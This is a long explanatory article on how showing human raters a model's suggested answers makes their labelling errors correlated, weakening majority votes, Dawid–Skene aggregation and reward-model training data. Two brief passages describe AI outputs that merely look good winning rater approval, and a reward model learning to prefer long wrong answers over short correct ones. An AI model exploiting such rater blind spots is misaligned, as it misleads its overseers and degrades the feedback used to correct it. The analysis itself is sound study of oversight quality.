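# Showing raters a model's answers before they label: effects on independent errors and the reliability of human feedback

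## Why several people label the same item, and where model suggestions come in

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgments about an AI system's output, or about the kind of material the system will have to handle. Developers use these judgments to train and test the system. The people are called raters or annotators, and whatever they judge is called an item. An item might be two chatbot replies to the same question, a sentence that may contain a factual error, or a social media post that may count as hate speech. Developers often have several raters judge the same item separately, because different people tend to make different mistakes, and a vote or an average removes some of those mistakes. A labelling tool can also show raters a model's answer before they decide. This may help each rater, but it may also lead all of them to make the same mistake, which a vote or an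 average would not remove.

### How people's judgments become training data

The best-known use of such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the technique with much of ChatGPT's success and divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to the kind of response raters preferred. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Because the reward model scores far more text than any rater reads, a habit the raters share, good or bad, can affect many responses they never saw.

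Raters may pick a label from a fixed list ("accurate", "inaccurate", "disputed"), give a score (for instance, from 1 to 5), or compare two responses and say which is better and by how much. Lambert notes that developers mostly train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary information.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail an NVIDIA dataset of roughly 40,000 comparisons. Each item consists of a prompt, usually one that a real user had typed to a chatbot, and responses from two different models. Under the written instructions, overall helpfulness matters most, followed by correctness and then clarity, and length should rarely matter. The instructions also cover awkward cases. If the prompt asks who won the 2024 European football championship, a response that correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city ranks above one that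 names England but gives the right date and city. The rater chooses one of six steps from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declares neither response valid, and writes a sentence or two of justification. Raters may search the internet but may not use language models.

Three to five people rate each item independently, and the developer then combines their answers into one. For labels, developers usually take a majority or plurality vote, which yields a committee label. Wang and colleagues collect numerical ratings, so they average them. They first discard any item that even one rater called invalid. For each remaining item, they keep the three ratings closest to each other, discard the item if those three are still more than two points apart, and otherwise round their mean. Some projects use far more raters. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between AI-generated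 images, had 9 to 19 raters judge each pair in its main dataset and used only pairs with very high agreement for training.

Developers also use human labels to test their systems. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains a reward model on "silver" labels from language models and checks it against "gold" labels from people. If a gold label is wrong, the check will count a correct judgment by the reward model as an error.

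Asking several people to label the same item can make the final label more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people online to check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. Majority voting alone raised this to 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

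The gain from using several raters depends on their errors being largely independent, meaning that one rater's mistake on an item does not make another rater's mistake on it more likely. Developers try to keep errors independent by collecting blind labels, which raters give without seeing a model's answer or anyone else's. This only partly works, because raters can all misread a vague instruction in the same way.

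Separate answers are also useful because disagreement can expose a bad question. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies without discussing them. For one task, they then rewrote the instructions to cover mixed cases, and their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If all three had first seen the same suggested answers, they might have agreed the first time and never found the problem with the instructions. Filters like NVIDIA's treat agreement as a sign of quality, which is reasonable when raters answer separately. But if raters agree because they saw the same suggestion, the item passes the filter even though their agreement isn't good evidence of its quality.

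### Why developers show raters a model's answer

One reason to use model suggestions is money. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as a small one, and quality control raises the price further. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), where people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, crowd workers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but used only some of the answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Models are much cheaper, at least by list price. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech on TikTok, puts 25,000 model labels at $29. At that study's rate for people, $44 for 530 labels, the same number would have cost around $2,000. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cautions that the fee for calling a model is different from what it costs to run one. Labeling with suggestions falls between the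 two in price. The developer still pays a person, but someone who only has to check an answer should get through more items than someone who starts from nothing.

A second reason is that some items are too hard for an unaided rater. As AI systems take on more complex work, raters have more trouble telling good answers from ones that merely look good, and raters who can't tell the difference will reward answers that merely look good. Jain and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for attempts to fix this by using AI to help people judge.

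The model is also often better at the task than the rater. The fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues built, which could use a search engine, matched the reference label on 87.7% of sentences, more than either the individual human rating or the committee label did. Nakamura and colleagues found something similar for text classification. On the seven tasks where the three of them agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61. All but the oldest of 13 language models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64, while crowd workers agreed with them consistently less. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the three coders had no joint training on the tasks, so they set a lower standard than a practised team would have. But both studies used models weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and it is probably now normal for a model to beat a typical crowd worker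 on such tasks.

Developers still have reasons to keep human raters. In the DeepMind study, people did better than the model on the sentences where the model's confidence was low. For some questions, such as which of two stories people enjoy more, the developer wants to measure human judgment itself. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest models available. Showing raters a model's answer looks like a way to get the benefit of both human and model judgment.

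### Three screens

A model suggestion is any answer from an AI system that a rater sees before finalizing their own label. These suggestions appear in quite different labeling interfaces.

The simplest way to show raters a model's suggestion is to pre-fill the label with the model's answer, which the rater then corrects or leaves alone. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examines this arrangement under its usual technical name, pre-annotation. Doing nothing counts as agreeing, so a label that a rater checked for two minutes and then accepted looks identical in the finished dataset to one that the rater never checked.

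Another kind of screen shows the rater a critique, written by a model, that lists possible flaws in the response under review. CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to find mistakes in code, is a well-known example of such a model. The rater still has to choose a label, but the critique directs their attention, and if they spend the available time on the listed flaws, they may not look for others.

The screen can also show a confidence percentage next to the model's verdict. Raters in some of the DeepMind experiments saw a line such as "Model Confidence: low (65%)". Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence, dropped badly formatted outputs, and used the most common rating as the verdict. The confidence was the share of correctly formatted outputs that gave that rating. They told raters to treat it as the chance that the model was right, which was roughly accurate for this model.

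It is hard to say how many of the labels used to train today's leading models came from screens like these. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed Google's published reports on Gemini and found no statement of how much human preference data there was or whether Google had filtered it.

### Automation bias and its relatives

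People worried about deferring to machines long before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A rater with this bias accepts the model's output instead of doing their own checking.

The classic experiment comes from aviation psychology in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this line of research, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the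 aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned this group that the aid could be wrong and assured them that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

On the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these results as 41% of events missed against 3%, and about 65% of false prompts followed. The students on average estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%, so blind faith doesn't seem to explain their errors.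 Aviation Today also describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert, then stated on a questionnaire that such an alert alone would not justify doing so.

Anchoring is a related but distinct effect in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own estimate toward it. An anchored rater may examine the item carefully and still end up too close to the suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) uses the term "anchoring" for the influence of a language model's labels on raters.

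Both effects matter only to the extent that they produce wrong labels. Researchers call it over-reliance when a rater follows a model that is wrong, and under-reliance when a rater fails to follow a model that is right. Under-reliance is easy to measure as the share of items that the model got right and the rater got wrong. Measuring over-reliance requires a comparison group, because people get some items wrong even without seeing a model's output. Jain and colleagues therefore test whether raters who saw the model's output did worse on the items it got wrong than raters who did not see it.

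### Better raters, more similar errors

In the flight experiment, students who had the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more correct on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed.

Aided students made about 11 errors each, compared with about 16 for unaided students, but more than half of the aided students' errors came on those same 12 events, where unaided students made almost none. If a committee of aided students had voted on each event, about two in three members would have followed a typical false directive. The committee would therefore usually have followed it too, and adding members would not have helped.

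A second study in Skitka's report came a little closer to testing such a committee. Forty-eight students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together, all with the same kind of aid. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. This is weak evidence about voting, since only one member of each pair pressed the buttons and the other also had arithmetic problems to solve. But it suggests that a second person looking at the same aid is a poor check on it.

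Model suggestions raise the same problem, because they can make each rater more accurate and still make the raters' errors alike. Five assisted raters may then give less information than five independent ones, and little more than a single rater on items the model gets wrong. Whether a developer benefits overall depends on how good the model is, and plausibly also on how much of its answer the raters see. Research on opinion dynamics, the study of how people's views shift as they learn of one another's, distinguishes three information regimes. Before answering, people may see none of the others' answers (no information), a summary such as the mean (aggregated information), or every answer (full information).

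## How averaging removes errors, and why shared errors survive it

People who see other answers before giving their own usually end up with more similar answers. Whether this makes the final label worse depends on how averaging or voting removes errors, which we can work out with simple algebra for scores and a little probability for labels.

### Scores: collective error and group diversity

Suppose $n$ raters score an item whose true score is $\theta$. Call their scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the mean of those scores $\bar{x}$. Each rater's error is the rater's distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

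$$x_i - \theta = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - \theta)$$

Now square both sides and average over the raters. The cross term vanishes, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 = (\bar{x} - \theta)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average individual error. On the right, the first term is the collective error and the second is the group diversity. So collective error equals average individual error minus group diversity. Social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem, and *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) measures crowds by the same three quantities. Diversity can't be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the raters' average squared error. *Prediction diversity and selective attention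 in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the result holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the raters worked independently.

More diversity does not necessarily reduce collective error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that individual error and diversity both depend on the same answers, so nobody can raise one and hold the other fixed. In one of its examples, diversity more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, and the collective error grows about fortyfold.

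Treating low diversity as an error in itself is the opposite mistake, and it matters more for labelling. Suppose three raters score an item 4, 7 and 10, and its true score is 6. They then see a suggested score, and each moves halfway toward it.

| Suggestion | Scores | Average individual error | Group diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 7, 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 5.5, 7, 8.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
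| 6 | 5, 6.5, 8 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 6.5, 8, 9.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Every suggestion cuts diversity to 1.5, but the collective error stays the same, falls or rises depending on where the suggestion moves the average. With a suggestion of 9, the raters' average individual error falls from 7 to 5.5, while the error of their average rises from 1 to 4.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show that the change in average individual error equals the change in collective error plus the change in diversity. When people converge, diversity falls, so average individual error falls more than collective error does, or rises less. People usually do converge. Diversity fell in 90% of the 2,236 trials that Pilgrim and Becker analyzed from six earlier sets of experiments. So if suggestions make individual raters more accurate, a developer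 still doesn't know whether the average of their ratings became more accurate.

### How many independent raters a group is worth

The theorem describes a set of answers that a developer already has. To decide how many raters to hire, the developer needs to know what error to expect. Page gives the expected collective error as

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{variance} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{covariance}$$

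Here the bias is the raters' average tendency to score too high or too low, the variance is how much a single rater's error varies, and the covariance is how much two raters' errors vary together. As $n$ grows, only the variance term shrinks to zero.

Leave bias aside for the moment, and suppose that each rater's error has variance $s^2$ and that the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$. The sum of $n$ errors then contains $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

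$$\frac{s^2\,(1 + (n-1)r)}{n}$$

If the errors of $n$ raters were independent, the variance of their mean rating would be $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single rater's error. When each pair of raters' errors has correlation $r$, the effective number of raters is $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, which is the number of independent raters that would give an equally precise mean.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
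|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the correlation between raters' errors is $r$, any number of raters is worth at most $1/r$ independent ones, so a correlation of 0.1 limits their value to that of ten independent raters. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same conclusion for information sources in general and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

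In recent measurements, panels of language models were worth only about two independent judges or fewer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on similar tasks and still found only about two effective votes when they counted answers as simply right or wrong. On preference data of the kind developers use to train reward models, *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between model judges of 0.49 to 0.71, which limits a panel of any size to two effective votes or fewer.

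Blind human raters do better, though they aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth between four and six independent ones. Those labels were drawn at random from 100 people per item, so the remaining correlation mostly reflects some items being harder than others.

A model suggestion adds another source of correlation. Suppose that the model's errors have the same variance as each rater's, that all these errors are independent, and that every rater moves halfway toward the suggestion. Each rater's error variance then drops by half, to $0.5s^2$. But the raters' errors now have a correlation of 0.5, so averaging five raters reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent raters would. The variance of their mean is $0.30s^2$, compared with $0.20s^2$ without the suggestion.

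The more raters there are, the more accurate the model has to be for its suggestion to improve their mean. With five such raters, the model's error variance would have to be below 0.6 of a single rater's, and with twenty, below 0.15.

The effective number also leaves out constant bias. If the model scores every item one point too high, half a point of that error stays in the mean however many raters there are. This error is the same on every item, so it doesn't affect $r$.

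### Votes: Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic result for labels is from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose that an item has two possible labels and that each rater picks the right one with the same probability $p$, independently of the other raters given the true label. If $p$ is above one half, the majority of an odd number of raters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With $p = 0.75$, the majority is right 84.4% of the time with three raters, 89.6% with five and 99.7% with 25. If $p$ is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

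"Given the true label" is the important part of the independence condition. Competent raters will often agree because they are responding to the same correct answer, and this does not violate the condition. The theorem fails when they agree for some further reason, such as a phrase in the item that misleads most of them.

Voting improves real raters' accuracy less than the theorem predicts, even when they work blind. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent, a committee of five would have reached about 90%. Presumably some sentences were hard for nearly everyone.

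### What copying does to a committee

A simple case with two possible labels shows how suggestions affect a vote. A rater who judges the item unaided is right with probability $p$, and the suggesting model is right with probability $m$. Each rater separately adopts the suggestion with probability $c$, the copying rate, and otherwise judges the item as if they had not seen the suggestion. An individual rater is then right with probability $(1-c)p + cm$.

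All committee members see the same suggestion, so the committee's accuracy has to be calculated separately for right and wrong suggestions. When the suggestion is right, each rater is right with probability $(1-c)p + c$. When it is wrong, only raters who didn't copy it can be right, so the probability drops to $(1-c)p$. The raters are independent in each case, so the usual formula for a majority applies. The committee's overall accuracy is the average of the two results, weighted by $m$ and $1-m$.

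If $p = 0.75$ and $c = 0.5$, each rater is right 87.5% of the time when the suggestion is right and 37.5% of the time when it is wrong. For a majority of five, those figures become 98.4% and 27.5%. If the model is right 88% of the time, the majority's overall accuracy is 0.88 × 0.984 + 0.12 × 0.275, or 89.9%.

| Raters | Blind | Copying, m = 0.88 | Copying, m = 0.80 | Copying, m = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
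| 1 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.775 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.842 | 0.700 |
| 25 | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.820 | 0.640 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

With the best of these models, a single rater gains 6.5 percentage points and a committee of five gains about a quarter of a point. With the 80% model, the single rater still gains, but the committee loses more than five points. A single rater benefits from any model that is right more than 75% of the time, but a committee of five needs a model that is right about 87.7% of the time to break even, which happens to be the accuracy of the DeepMind fact-checking model.

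In the copying columns, moving from five raters to 25 makes the result worse. A large committee almost always returns whatever label its typical member is more likely to choose. On an item that the model gets wrong, each rater is right with probability $(1-c)p$, and if that is below one half, extra raters only make the wrong answer more certain. This happens whenever

$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

With $p = 0.75$, the threshold is one third. Above it, a very large committee reproduces the model's answers, including its mistakes. Mathematicians who study juries get the same threshold for voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader.

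Below the threshold, suggestions can help. If raters copy only a fifth of the time, each is still right on 60% of the items the model gets wrong, so adding raters corrects more of its mistakes. With the 88% model, a committee of five reaches an accuracy of 0.911, higher than with blind labelling or heavier copying.

With $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.88$, the raters' errors have a correlation of only about 0.18, but that is enough to make five raters worth 2.9 independent ones. A developer who saw the correlation alone might well think it harmless.

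The copying rate of one half is an illustration, but a plausible one, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed about two thirds of the wrong directives. The bigger simplifications are that every item is equally hard and that raters' own mistakes are independent of the model's. If people tend to fail on the same items as the model, the blind committee is less accurate than the table shows, so copying lowers its accuracy by less. The results also depend on when raters copy. They will do better than these figures if they copy mostly when the suggestion is right, and may do worse if they copy mostly when an item is hard and those are also the items the model gets wrong.

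### Why Dawid–Skene becomes overconfident

Many developers want something better than a plain vote, because some raters are more careful than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers, and applied the method to patient records. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and compares each rater's labels with that guess to estimate how often the rater mistakes one label for another. It then uses those error rates to recompute how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

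Recomputing the probabilities requires Condorcet's independence condition. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, the method multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers, given the true label, to get the probability of the whole set. Suppose three raters who are each right 75% of the time all choose the same one of two equally common labels. Each answer favours that label by 3 to 1, so multiplying the odds gives 27 to 1. But if two of the raters copied the third, the real odds are still 3 to 1. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, describes this error as counting the same evidence several times.

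Copying also distorts the estimated error rates, because without known answers the method estimates reliability from agreement. In the copying model with the 60% suggestions, any two raters agree on 68% of items, compared with 62.5% when they work blind. Independent raters who agreed that often would be about 80% accurate, so the raters appear to have improved, although their accuracy has dropped from 75% to 67.5%. Based on the inflated figure, a unanimous committee of five has less than a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but in the copying model it is wrong 11% of the time. This happens because the method treats the hidden variable that best explains the raters' agreement as the truth, and that variable is now the model's answer.

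Studies of other correlated judges find the same pattern. In a master's thesis on methods for evaluating medical tests, Torrance (1994) found that they most commonly underestimate the error rates of dependent observers and overestimate those of any independent observers in the same group. A careful rater who ignores the suggestions could therefore get less weight than the people who copy them. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On that dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than a plain majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%). Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case with three annotators in which assuming independence almost certainly gives the wrong label, even when each annotator's accuracy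 is known correctly. They also prove that in some cases adding more annotators never closes the gap.

Statisticians have built methods that allow for correlation between raters. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) argues that human crowd workers' labels are correlated in practice, and its method had the highest average accuracy of the ten methods compared across 17 datasets. Berti-Equille's more direct method gives each group of near-copies roughly one vote in total. In a pool of 13 AI agents whose largest group was also the least accurate, this raised accuracy on 10,000 questions from 67.4% to 70.7%.

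But discounting the largest group only helped when that group was weaker than the other agents, and it did harm when the group was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell the two situations apart without known answers. A developer who wanted to discount raters' agreement with a model's suggestion would face the same problem, because discounting is sensible if the model is worse than the raters but wasteful if it is better. A small set of items with known answers may be enough to find out which is true. On three of Berti-Equille's four benchmarks, 20 labelled questions were enough to pick out a single agent that beat every method of combining the answers.

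### What a reward model learns from the remaining errors

A reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so errors in individual comparisons can still cancel out. Suppose that raters choose the worse of two responses a quarter of the time, whatever the responses contain. A response that ought to win every comparison then wins 75% of them. That is still a clear majority, so with enough data the reward model puts the responses in the right order, though with a smaller margin between them. The errors mainly increase the amount of data needed. They halve the apparent strength of a preference, so measuring a slight preference equally well takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

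An error shared by all the raters of one item therefore isn't necessarily a problem for training. If the suggesting model's mistakes followed no pattern from item to item, voting wouldn't remove them, but the reward model would have nothing consistent to learn from them. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) draws the same distinction for yes-or-no labels. A developer who knows each annotator's error rates can correct for them even if the annotators aren't independent, but a single correction may fail if the error rates vary with the item's features.

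Language models' mistakes often follow a pattern. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. About half of their answers on those items were "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of the dataset.

Suppose the suggesting model is right on 90% of comparisons, and its only mistake is to pick a long wrong answer over a short correct one. Five raters with $p = 0.75$ and $c = 0.5$ then produce committee labels that are 91.3% accurate overall, slightly better than the 89.6% they would reach blind. But on comparisons between long wrong answers and short correct ones, their accuracy falls from 89.6% to 27.5%. The long wrong answer wins 72% of those comparisons in the training data, and collecting more labels in the same way would estimate that percentage more precisely without lowering it. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that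 the suggestions had helped, but a language model trained against the resulting reward model would earn higher scores for long wrong answers than for short correct ones.

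## An experiment comparing no, averaged and full information about others' answers

The three information regimes come from an experiment that Lorenz and colleagues ran at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, and published in 2011. When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became more alike and individual students moved closer to the truth. The group's average didn't get worse, but it didn't get significantly better. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that seeing others' answers can undermine the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's average to be more accurate than most of its members, which is a broader claim than their data support. Later experiments found gains in some set-ups and losses in others.

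### What the students saw

Lorenz and colleagues recruited 144 students and split them into 12 groups of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, could not talk to the others or look anything up, and answered six factual questions about geography and crime. They picked questions that the students probably couldn't answer exactly but could guess sensibly.

Each student answered every question five times in a row. What they learned between answers depended on the regime:

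- With no information, they saw only their own previous answer.
- With aggregated information, they saw the arithmetic mean of all 12 answers from the previous round, along with their own previous answer.
- With full information, they saw a chart with one line per student, tracing everyone's answers through all the earlier rounds. They also saw a list of the latest 12 numbers and their own previous answer.

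Every group answered two questions under each regime, in random order. Each regime therefore produced 24 sets of group answers, four for each question.

All five answers could earn money. An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, one within 20% earned 0.70, and one within 40% earned 0.35. Nobody gained by agreeing with the others or by beating them, and the students learned the right answer and their earnings only after the fifth round. So students who moved toward the others' answers presumably did so because they thought the others might know something. The students rated their confidence in their first and last answers from 1 to 6, and nobody else in the group saw those ratings.

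This is a mild kind of influence, because the students couldn't argue or claim special knowledge, as a criminologist might on a question about murders.

### The mean on the screen was too high

Most students guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. The table gives the averages of all the first answers, which students gave before seeing anyone else's.

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
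|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| Zurich's population gain in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, converted back to an ordinary number. It gives very large answers much less weight than the arithmetic mean does: the geometric mean of 100 and 10,000 is 1,000, while their arithmetic mean is 5,050. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than a student's own first answer in only 21.3% of cases, while the average on a logarithmic scale was closer in 77.1%. Lorenz and colleagues therefore divided each answer by the true value and used the logarithms of the results to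 calculate collective error and group diversity.

The researchers still showed the students the arithmetic mean, because most people don't know what a geometric mean is. Students in the aggregated regime therefore saw a number that was usually too high, and often far too high.

An arithmetic mean is also easy to distort. A few students entered huge numbers to see how far the group's mean would jump. Others did the same under full information to draw a steep line on the chart, but the list in that condition still showed everyone else's answers. The researchers excluded the inflated answers from their analysis.

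### Diversity, range and confidence

Lorenz and colleagues report three effects. The first, the "social influence effect", is a loss of diversity without a gain in accuracy. Under both aggregated and full information, group diversity fell sharply over the five rounds, while collective error did not fall significantly. When students saw only their own answers, neither changed much. With 24 sets of answers per regime, though, a modest improvement in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

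The second is the range reduction effect, in which the truth ends up near the edge of the group's answers or outside them. For example, an official who asks several experts for a number and assumes that the truth lies somewhere in the middle of their answers will be mistaken if the experts have all converged on a wrong value.

To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues devised a wisdom-of-crowd indicator. Sort the $n$ answers from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and call the truth $\theta$. The indicator is the largest $i$ for which

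$$x_{(i)} \le \theta \le x_{(n-i+1)}$$

It is the largest $i$ for which the truth lies between the $i$-th lowest and the $i$-th highest answer. With 12 answers, it is 6 if the truth lies between the two middle answers and 0 if the truth lies outside the range of answers.

Suppose six people estimate the number of murders, which was 198, and answer 60, 110, 150, 260, 400 and 900. The truth lies between the third and fourth answers, so the indicator is 3, the highest possible value for six people. After seeing each other's answers, they revise their own to 180, 200, 204, 206, 210 and 215. Now only one answer is below the truth, and the indicator drops to 1.

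The indicator was about one unit lower when participants saw the average of others' answers, or all of them, than when they saw none. An official would therefore have to widen the middle range by one answer at each end to be sure it contained the true value.

However, the indicator can fall even when the answers become more accurate. In the murder example, all six people end up closer to the truth and their arithmetic mean improves from 313 to 202.5, but the indicator falls because the answers have clustered slightly to one side of the truth. A lower value is a problem for someone who uses the spread of the answers to judge how uncertain they are, but not necessarily for someone who uses only the average.

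The third effect was that students who saw others' answers, whether averaged or in full, gained more confidence between their first and last answers than students who saw only their own. Lorenz and colleagues consider this added confidence misleading, because the group's average had not become significantly more accurate.

### Averaged information compared with full information

The indicator fell more under aggregated information than under full information, meaning that the truth moved closer to the edge of the range of answers. But collective error, the error of the average answer, declined slightly under social influence, especially under aggregated information, although the significance tests only partly support this decline.

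Lorenz and colleagues attribute the improvement to the skew in the answers. On all six questions, the group's geometric mean was below the truth and its arithmetic mean was above it. Showing students the arithmetic mean therefore pulled their low answers up toward the truth.

This was partly luck. On the population density question, the truth is about a ninth of the way from the geometric mean (132) to the arithmetic mean (2,644) on a logarithmic scale. A group that moved that far would have reached the right answer, but one that moved more than about two ninths of the way would have ended up further from the truth than it started. If the students had tended to guess too high, any move towards the arithmetic mean would have taken them further from the truth. Lorenz and colleagues say that the effect may differ for other questions.

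The comparison therefore mixes the effect of students seeing a summary rather than every answer with the effect of that summary being misleadingly high. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, separated the two by showing the geometric mean instead. They had 216 people in groups of 12 answer 42 questions, such as the number of marbles in a jar or the population of Tokyo. After a first answer, each person received information about one to 11 other people's answers and then answered again. Some groups saw the individual answers, either sorted or in random order. Others saw only the geometric mean of those answers and how many it included.

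Individual accuracy improved by a similar amount in every condition. But people moved further toward a single average than toward separate answers, and further still when the average came from more people. One likely reason is that an average doesn't let people see how much the others disagree. The stronger pull of an average also fits the Zürich result that the range of answers narrowed around the wrong place more often under aggregated information. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that one format generally leads to more accurate answers.

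### Farrell's objection

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the Zürich data and pointed out that individual students gave answers closer to the truth after seeing other people's answers. These answers would also have earned them more money, and Farrell linked the students' higher confidence to these higher rewards.

In *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011), the original researchers accept that individuals improved but deny that this undermines their conclusion. They argue that the higher rewards were predictable from the diversity prediction theorem, since the students' answers converged while their collective error stayed about the same. They also point out that the students rated their confidence before learning what they had earned, so success could not have caused that confidence.

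The paper mainly warns about an outside observer who sees a range of confident opinions and concludes that the truth must lie somewhere between them. That inference is reasonable from the first round of answers but risky from the fifth. The paper calls the result "collective tunnel vision".

Farrell has the stronger argument about confidence. The students were rating their own answers, which had become more accurate on average, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. But Rauhut and colleagues are right that a group doesn't necessarily become more accurate when its members do.

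### Discussion made individuals more accurate

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found the Zürich result surprising because earlier research had generally found that structured exchanges of opinion helped. They asked University of Pennsylvania undergraduates 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building and the share of Americans who were Catholic. In one condition, people answered twice on their own. In the other two, they answered alone, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to 10, and then answered again in private. The chat page listed everyone's first answer and confidence rating, so people had full information about others' answers, along with any reasons given in the chat. Each condition had 92 to 96 people.

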